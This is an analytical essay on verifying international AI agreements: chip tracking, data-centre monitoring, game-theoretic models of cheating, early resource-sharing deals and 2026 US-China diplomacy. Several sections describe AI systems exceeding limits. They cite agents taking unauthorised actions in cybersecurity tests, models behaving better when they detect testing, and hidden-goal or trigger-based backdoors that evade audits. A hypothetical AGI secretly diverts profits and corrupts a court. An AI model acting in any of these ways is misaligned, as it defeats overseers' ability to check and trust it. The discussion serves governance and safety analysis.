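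The draft treaty would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, and enforcing that ban would require monitoring people. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest banned research. These measures would reveal a lot about a country's scientists and companies, and the draft acknowledges that sensitive information might leak. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how to check such bans, warns that work like this could also show people how to evade them.

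Checking a known chip's location reveals much less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Governments could test the method through export controls before relying on it in a treaty.

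A government could still claim that some chips had broken or gone missing and move them to a secret site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. A missing chip would stop working when its licence expired, but the scheme wouldn't affect the many existing chips that don't need a licence.

### Finding out which system is running

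Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that reports from developers cannot replace outside checks. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. And if inspectors could see everything, they would also see commercial and military secrets.

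According to an article in Lawfare, one side can use cryptography to run an agreed program on its private data and show the other side only the result, along with evidence that the program ran correctly. Some recent Nvidia chips already support a version of this for less sensitive work, but military work would need far better security. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

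*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed for this kind of verification. One would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspecting country would keep the hashes and later pick some at random. The operator would then have to send the original data behind those hashes to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and check that the results match, without showing the data to the inspectors.

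Random checks are effective because the operator can't predict which records the inspectors will choose. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, inspectors who check 3,200 records have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>). Neither country has to trust a processor made by the other. The operator can see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it consists only of hashes.

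Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months. The device could not find a second data centre or judge whether the declared work was legal. It would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building through the cables, but it wouldn't stop the work itself. Someone would still have to watch the building in case the results left another way.

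With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the tamper-resistant devices that could enforce rules on AI chips, a small extra processor next to the chip could record how much computation a training run used, what kind of data it used and which safety tests the model underwent. The processor could then confirm that the run met the agreed rules without revealing anything else. But it could not determine what the computation was for. It could hardly detect whether the chip was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs.

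The processor and its secure casing have not been built, and no international body exists yet to oversee production. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that the technology may take several years. The country that makes the devices might also hide a flaw in them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that rivals could design the devices together and justify every choice, or could each supply a processor and have the device shut down if the two give different results.

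Inspectors would also pick one in every 1,000 finished devices at random and test it extensively. If someone slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would pick at least one 63% of the time. If someone slipped in ten, the chance would be only 1%. Sampling is therefore a good defence against large secret training runs, which need many chips, but a poor one against theft of a finished model, which might take only one compromised device.

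### Why behaviour is the hardest thing to check

Even if both countries have found all the chips and know exactly which model is running, they have only a file of numbers whose workings, as the draft treaty notes, remain mostly opaque. Inspectors must therefore rely largely on tests. If a system misbehaves in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. The situation that matters most, an order to use a decisive military advantage, has never arisen.

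Even if both sides trained the system together, engineers from one side could secretly teach it to change its behaviour when it received a certain signal, and ordinary tests would never include that signal. Inspection software could contain a similar trick, so inspectors who used an AI to examine the system would need to check that AI too. Each side could bring its own tools, so that a saboteur would have to fool both sets. But to use those tools on a rival's national AI, inspectors would need access to its weights, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model.

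Audits offer some encouraging evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, partly by studying the model's internal workings (interpretability). The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. So audits can work, at least when nobody is trying hard to defeat them, but the successful teams had the kind of access that rival states would be most reluctant to give. Even companies in the same country find it difficult to agree to test each other's models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

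A successful audit might also go out of date quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that someone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, so inspectors would have to confirm that the model in use was still the one they had tested. A system that refuses to help dominate other countries might still help build a successor that doesn't refuse. One possible remedy is to train each system to work only on successors that have the same restriction.

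This remedy would have to keep working through many generations of AI, but developers can't yet make even one generation follow instructions reliably. It would also stop people from correcting a restriction that turned out to be a mistake, and someone could use the same method to make bad goals permanent.

### Whether AI systems keep rules

Rivals so far have little reason to trust an AI without checking it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) cites a report from Britain's AI Security Institute that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cybersecurity tests. The actions caused no known harm. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concludes that developers should have to prove that their systems are safe. Researchers have also found that some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested,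 which makes good results less reassuring.

Rule-breaking might also spread from one agent to another. An agent that rarely cheats when it works alone might cheat more often after seeing a teammate get away with it, and might carry the habit over to new tasks. A treaty AI would probably consist of many agents working together, so inspectors who tested them one at a time might find them almost perfectly honest and still be badly wrong about how they would behave as a group.

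Agents that break rules to help their owners could also undermine agreements made before AGI exists. Suppose companies X and Y agree to share the profits from AGI and to follow the same safety rules, so that neither has to race. Y later tells its AGI to make as much money as possible for Y's shareholders. The AGI secretly sets up a business outside Y and sends the profits directly to the shareholders, so X can't claim its share. It might also corrupt the court that hears X's complaint. X can foresee this, so it will probably refuse the deal.

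Advocates of law-following AI propose that two companies entering an agreement promise to use only advanced agents that obey it and the law. A neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, would examine the agents and how the companies trained them. If the agreement was unclear, the agents would have to follow the stricter reading. Neither company could use AI against the other in court unless both had equal access to it.

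This is a sensible plan for companies that share a legal system. It would help states less, because national law doesn't always require a government to keep its treaties. The US Congress, for example, can pass a law that overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. An AI that obeyed American law might then help break the treaty, so the other side would want the AI to obey the treaty itself. In either case, someone has to verify that the agents are law-abiding, which is again the problem of checking behaviour.

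### Devices that need less trust

*Demonstrating Restraint* also considers ways for the United States to reassure rivals without proving what its AI's goals are. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Rivals would need to know only where the chips were and how much the United States depended on them. But this has the same weakness as a cash deposit, since a country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back or manage without them.

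An "active shield" would be a weapon that could fire only in response to aggression. To trust it, a rival would have to examine the weapon closely and know that the United States had few ordinary weapons. The shield would have to detect an attack even though its owner might try to fake one and an enemy might try to hide one. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. It only has to determine its location, which is much easier than determining whether a war has started.

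A third device would automatically cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. *Demonstrating Restraint* compares this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept the result. A physical switch would not need their cooperation, but it could do enormous damage if an enemy triggered it with false evidence.

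All three devices are speculative, and none would detect preparations for an attack. They might still be useful because a rival may not need complete reassurance. It may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States would use such an advantage to destroy it. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that in these cases even modest evidence of restraint could prevent a war.

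### How much detection is enough

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats successfully and loses 40 if others catch it. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* on average. This is zero when *p* is 20%, so at any higher probability the state should expect to lose by cheating. If the state could keep its gain even after others caught it, the probability would have to exceed 25%.

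Inspectors also have to discover a secret project before it is finished. If they have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, they have a 46% chance of catching a project that takes a year, but only a 14% chance of catching one that takes three months. AI that speeds up research could therefore make an adequate inspection system inadequate, even if the monthly chance of discovery stayed the same.

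Larger penalties could make up for poor detection, but they increase the harm from false accusations. With a penalty of 400, the chance of detection would need to exceed only about 2.4%. But if inspectors have a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest state, the larger penalty raises that state's expected loss from 2 to 20, and it may refuse to sign.

If successful cheating wins everything, no penalty can deter it, because nobody can punish the winner. Only detecting the cheating before it succeeds can help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models this case. Each side gets 1 if both keep the agreement. If one cheats, a race follows that has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe for both. Winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. If the first to cheat wins with probability *q* when there is no catastrophe, cheating is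 worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *q* on average. Keeping the agreement is therefore better as long as *q* is below about 74%.

That leaves inspectors some room for error, since early detection would let the other side rejoin the race with nearly even odds. But the result depends heavily on what winning is worth. If winning is worth 2, cheating first is worthwhile with only a 56% chance of winning. Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it probably is. If losing the race were worth 0.3, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%.

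The model also gives a reason to prefer chips that only report violations to chips that block them. A state that secretly learned to disable the block could race ahead while its rivals' chips still restricted them. If the chips only report violations, a state that catches a cheat can immediately stop following the rules too.

### Tests that would settle the question

Governments could test how well they can find hidden chips by hiding some from each other. Each side would set up clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips and tell only a referee where they were, and the other side would search for them. A 1,000-chip cluster needs 12 days to reach the draft treaty's limit, so a ban on large training runs would look practical if searchers usually found clusters of that size within that time. If they took months, the ban would depend largely on trust.

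Rival teams could test whether inspectors can tell which system is running by fitting a working data centre with network devices like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed. One team would try to run undeclared work and get the results out, the other would try to learn the operator's secrets, and the devices would have to stop both.

To test whether auditors can verify an AI's behaviour, one country could train 100 systems and secretly sabotage half of them, and auditors from the other country would try to identify which. The detection rate they need depends on the treaty. A 20% rate might deter cheating in the first example above, but an armed treaty AI would need a much better audit. In the earlier example of an armed AI, B could accept at most an 11% risk that it was secretly loyal to A. If B initially thought there was a 50% chance of sabotage, the audit would have to catch at least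 87.5% of sabotaged systems, even if it never raised a false alarm.

The saboteurs should know the auditors' methods and have plenty of time to prepare, since a real enemy would. Some of the flaws should appear only when many agents work together, or only in a successor that the system helps to build. The organisers should also repeat the contest with auditors who see only what a rival state would show them, because in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the one team without access to the weights and training data failed.

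## Would a deal be struck before one side wins?

Once a country has a decisive strategic advantage, it no longer needs its rival's agreement, so inspections are of no use to the rival. In a March 2026 paper, Forethought argues that great powers have most to gain from agreeing to share the future while neither knows who will win. It compares such a deal to house insurance, which can benefit both the owner and the insurer only if they agree to it before lightning strikes the house.

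### What an early deal is worth

Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. With a deal, each will control 5,000. The paper assumes that both countries have logarithmic utility, so they value every tenfold increase in resources equally, whether it is from 10 units to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

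A country that wins with probability *p* then has an expected utility of *p* × log<sub>10</sub>(10,000) + (1 − *p*) × log<sub>10</sub>(1), or 4*p*. A guaranteed 10<sup>4*p*</sup> units, or 10,000<sup>*p*</sup>, would be equally good. At even odds that is 100 units, so the country would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000 to the gamble.

An even split suits both countries as long as each one's chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, the stronger country wants more than half. Some deal is always possible in this model, but there is less to gain from it as the winner becomes clearer.

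| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

This gives both sides a reason to hurry. Suppose the odds are even now, but next year one country will make a breakthrough that gives it a 90% chance of winning, and each country is equally likely to be the one that does. Waiting a year would cut the amount left to share from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever country made the breakthrough. Forethought proves that in this model the expected gain from a deal never rises with delay, whatever the odds are today. A country that is ahead may still want to hold out for better terms, but its rival can offset this by offering it a larger share now.

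### How much depends on attitudes to risk

If the countries value every unit equally, they no longer gain from a deal. At even odds, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,000.5 to each country, slightly more than the 5,000 each would get from the deal. The case for early deals therefore depends on risk aversion or on losses from conflict. If the struggle destroyed a tenth of the winner's prize, for example, the gamble would be worth 4,500.5, and both countries would again prefer to share.

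For attitudes between these extremes, the results also fall in between. If utility is the square root of resources, for example, the gamble at even odds is worth about 2,550, and both sides would accept an even split only if each has between a 30% and a 70% chance of winning.

Risk aversion also determines how overconfident two countries can be and still reach a deal. Forethought assumes that both countries agree on the odds, but rivals often don't, as with Russia and Japan in 1904. With logarithmic utility, a deal remains possible unless each country puts its own chance of winning above about 92%. With square-root utility, the limit is about 70%. If the countries value every unit of resources equally and conflict uses up none, even slight overconfidence on both sides rules out a deal.

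Governments probably view such a gamble differently. One that mainly wants its people to be safe and prosperous should care far more about the first hundred units than about the last thousand, while one that wants to spread its ideology across as many star systems as possible might value them almost equally. The gamble also looks better if the loser keeps more. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the gamble at even odds would be worth 1,000 units to a country with logarithmic utility, ten times as much as before. A country that expects its rival to be a generous winner therefore has less reason to insure itself.

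The model also assumes that both governments expect someone to win outright. Leaders who think a decisive advantage is unrealistic will see no need to insure against losing. By the time events convince them otherwise, the odds may no longer be close to even.

A large gain from agreement also leaves a lot of room for bluffing, since two countries equally likely to win would both accept any split that gives each at least 1% of the total. An even split is an obvious compromise, but a country that thinks it is slightly ahead may spend months trying to get more.

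### Deals about future wealth and moral questions

The paper's other two kinds of early deal are mainly for individuals. One depends on how rich the world becomes. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if AGI opens up vast resources in space and 10 units if it doesn't, and both outcomes are equally likely. Annie doesn't mind risk, so this future is worth 55 units to her. Bob has logarithmic utility, so it is worth 31.6 to him. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units in the rich world and Annie will give Bob 8 in the poor one. This raises the value of the future to 66 for Annie and 35.5 for Bob.

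The remaining kind of deal depends on the answer to a moral question. Ava and Ben each have 50 units. Both think a certain moral theory has a 10% chance of being correct. If it is, Ava thinks each unit could do 100 times as much good. Ben values his units equally either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, in exchange for 6 of hers if it isn't. The deal nearly doubles the good Ava expects to do, from 545 to 1,039.6, and raises Ben's expected holdings from 50 units to 50.4.

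Someone would have to decide whether the theory was correct. Forethought suggests asking an AI that both parties trust, on an agreed date and in agreed words. This seems the weakest part of the plan, because the choice of AI and the wording could determine the answer. Forethought acknowledges that the parties would have to negotiate over both.

The law is also an obstacle. Most of the wealth that people would want to pledge doesn't exist yet, so they can't put it in escrow, and in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income they expect from a future contract. This would matter less if governments auctioned resources in space, much as the United States auctions radio spectrum, because people could then stake money they already have. But if a government gave every citizen a free claim on those resources, the claims might be worth far more than everyone's savings, in which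 case only a pledge of future income would be large enough to matter.

Great powers can make such a pledge without a court's permission, but no court can enforce it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised this objection, pointing out that stronger parties have often broken their deals.

### Growing in step

Two parties could keep a deal enforceable by preventing either from becoming much stronger than the other. Forethought suggests that two powers could expand together, maintaining their initial balance, with each retaliating if the other grows too fast. They would then rely on a long series of small promises instead of one enormous one.

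The earlier prisoner's dilemma, played repeatedly, shows when this could work. In each round, both powers get 3 if they keep to the plan and 1 if they race, while a lone cheat gets 5. Suppose each keeps to the plan until the other cheats, and then races forever. Let *δ* be how much the next round counts compared with this one. Keeping to the plan is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*<sup>2</sup> + …, or 3/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping to the plan is at least as good when *δ* is 0.5 or more. At 0.6, it is worth 7.5 and cheating is worth 6.5.

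But if one breach is decisive, the victim can't retaliate. The cheat then gets 5 in every round instead of 3, however patient the parties are. If a breach has only a probability *d* of being decisive, cooperation requires *δ* × (1 − *d*) to be at least 0.5. When *d* is 30%, the next round has to count at least 71% as much as this one, and when *d* is above 50%, cooperation fails however patient the parties are.

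Secrecy has a similar effect. If cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them before the other side responds, and *δ* has to be at least 0.84. So each power must be able to see how fast the other is growing and react before it gets far ahead.

Cold War arms control met these conditions fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from space, and later by inspection. When each side had thousands of warheads, a few dozen hidden ones would not have decided a war. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that both countries stayed vulnerable to retaliation. AI is a harder case because a better algorithm, unlike chips and power stations, isn't visible, and one discovery could be worth more than many data centres.

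### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Each side could also keep a way to disable the other's AI. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2025, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. A state that expected this response would have little reason to try.

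Forethought points out that a state facing the threat of sabotage would need a much larger lead before it gained by breaking a deal. In the repeated game, this threat lowers the probability that a breach is decisive. If that probability fell from 60% to 20%, cooperation would go from impossible to stable for any two powers that valued the next round at least 63% as much as the present one.

Critics doubt that the threat would be clear or strong enough. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but no obvious event marks when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A state that expected sabotage could also spread its data centres out or bury them. Bombing the data centres of a nuclear power might start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

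Sabotage might also do too little damage to deter anyone. Suppose a state gets a payoff of 60 by keeping a deal and 100 by breaking away successfully. If failure means a ruinous conflict that leaves it with 20, breaking away is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. If sabotage would only delay the project and leave the state with 50, a chance above 20% is enough. The threat of sabotage therefore looks more useful for buying time to negotiate than as a permanent arrangement.

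### Faster change and higher stakes

Rapid progress makes it harder to keep a bargain. In Powell's theory, bargaining fails when power shifts too far between one round and the next. In the earlier examples, with a prize of 10 and combined war costs of 2, the limit is a shift of 20 percentage points in the chance of winning. If that chance moves by 3 points a month and the two states can revise their terms every six months, the shift per round is 18 points, so peace can hold. If AI doubles that pace, the shift is 36 points and the bargain fails, unless the states can revise their terms every three months.

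AI might help governments reach a deal before one side wins, since AI delegates could draft and compare proposals in hours. But some steps would be hard to speed up. Inspectors have to reach the sites, leaders have to decide, and a US treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Research done by AI systems faces fewer such delays, so power could easily start to shift faster than governments can renegotiate.

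Faster research would also leave inspectors less time to catch a secret project. Balanced growth might therefore work as long as a hidden effort takes years to pay off, but fail once it takes only months.

Optimists usually reply that higher stakes put more pressure on the parties to settle, but whether this is right depends on how the losses from war change. If the prize grew from 10 to 100 while a war still destroyed only 2, the bargain would survive a shift in power of at most 2 percentage points, down from 20. If a war destroyed 20, the limit would return to 20 points. New weapons could make war far more destructive, but a cyberattack that disabled an enemy's forces in an hour might let one side win with few losses.

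Risk-averse parties face both pressures at once. Suppose the prize is again 10,000 units and both sides have logarithmic utility. B has only a 10% chance of winning a peaceful race, but would have an even chance in a war today, which would destroy half the prize. To B, waiting is worth the same as a guaranteed 2.5 units, and attacking is worth about 71. B would therefore accept any guaranteed share above 71 units, which is less than 1% of the total. War is also worth only 71 to A, so A would be willing to offer thousands. If B can believe the offer, both can do much better than they would in a war. If B can't believe it, B will attack, because it prefers war to waiting.

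Higher stakes make credible promises more valuable, but no easier to make. The AI needed to enforce a deal might also come too late, since the powers gain most from signing while the odds are close to even. Forethought accepts that the means of enforcement would be relatively untested if the powers signed early, but is still more hopeful than not that such a deal is possible, partly because the parties could combine several methods. An early deal would probably have to rely on balanced growth to keep the peace until stronger means of enforcement were ready.

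### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China took some early diplomatic steps in 2026, but none limits what either country may build. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Less than two weeks earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless.

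After the two presidents met in Washington later that week, both governments announced the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House and China's State Council. In them, the governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

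Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher quoted by Lim and Kok, sees it as an advantage that the channel doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first. It could help them find out early in a crisis what has happened. That would be valuable in a repeated game, where a power that mistakes an accident for cheating may retaliate and end the cooperation. If the channel cut the risk of this from 5% to 1% per round, for example, cooperation would last an average of 100 rounds instead of 20.

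But a US-China channel helps only if the other side answers. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. By mid-November 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

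Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026).

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention military decisions. The evidence for the military understanding therefore comes from Bessent's description. The understanding would extend one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision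 to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

The presidents also differed on regulation, which Trump warned in Shenzhen could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These talks deal with accidents and misunderstandings. A deal to share future resources, or even to grow at the same pace, would be a far larger step.

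### Whether a treaty AI could obey the human rule

Taken literally, the understanding Bessent described would forbid the strongest kind of treaty AI, which would need no one's permission to attack a state that broke the treaty. The understanding would also forbid machines that retaliate automatically.

Governments could comply by letting the AI identify a breach and having people decide whether to use force. But then a state that broke the agreement could escape punishment by persuading, bribing or frightening those people. If both governments had to approve, the guilty one would refuse. It might find a panel of officials from other countries harder to block, but such a panel could be captured, which is the problem the AI was supposed to solve.

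Both legislatures could also approve a list of breaches and responses in advance, after which the AI would act alone. Bessent said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". A lawyer could argue that voting for the list counts as involvement, but that reading seems strained, since the rule is presumably meant to let someone stop a mistaken attack.

The design in which each country's automated army obeys the treaty fits much better. A human would have to order every attack, and the AI would refuse any order that broke the treaty. This satisfies Bessent's version of the rule, because the AI never starts an attack. It might not satisfy Xi's broader demand for human control, since the treaty works only if a president can't override the AI's refusal. Penalties that don't involve military force, such as chips that stop working after a violation, would also fit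 Bessent's rule.

The understanding permits AI that restrains armies but largely rules out AI that commands them. The two governments could change it later, but it is sensible for now because nobody can yet build an AI that should be trusted with that command, and a mistaken attack could be catastrophic.

### Signs of which pressure is winning

Observers could compare how fast the two governments reach agreements with how fast the balance of power shifts. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026 and formally established it in September. That took about four months, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. If later, harder agreements take years while the lead in AI changes every few months, diplomacy is too slow to keep up with the balance of power.

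What the talks cover will also be informative. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release. A shared way of measuring what models can do would give the two countries part of what they need for balanced growth. Exchanging figures on chips and electricity would help more, especially if each side could check the other's figures. The next serious AI incident will test the channel, because an early and accurate warning would show that a government was willing to admit a problem to its rival.

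Defending against sabotage would make an early deal less likely. A state that expects an attack may scatter its data centres, put air defences around them or hide its most capable systems. These are reasonable precautions, but together they would make growth harder to observe and give rivals a reason to strike early.

The best evidence that a deal was becoming more likely than a win by one side would be a major concession from the leading country, such as accepting a limit that its rival could verify. So far the United States has been trying to extend its lead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump and Xi are due to meet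 again in Miami in mid-December.
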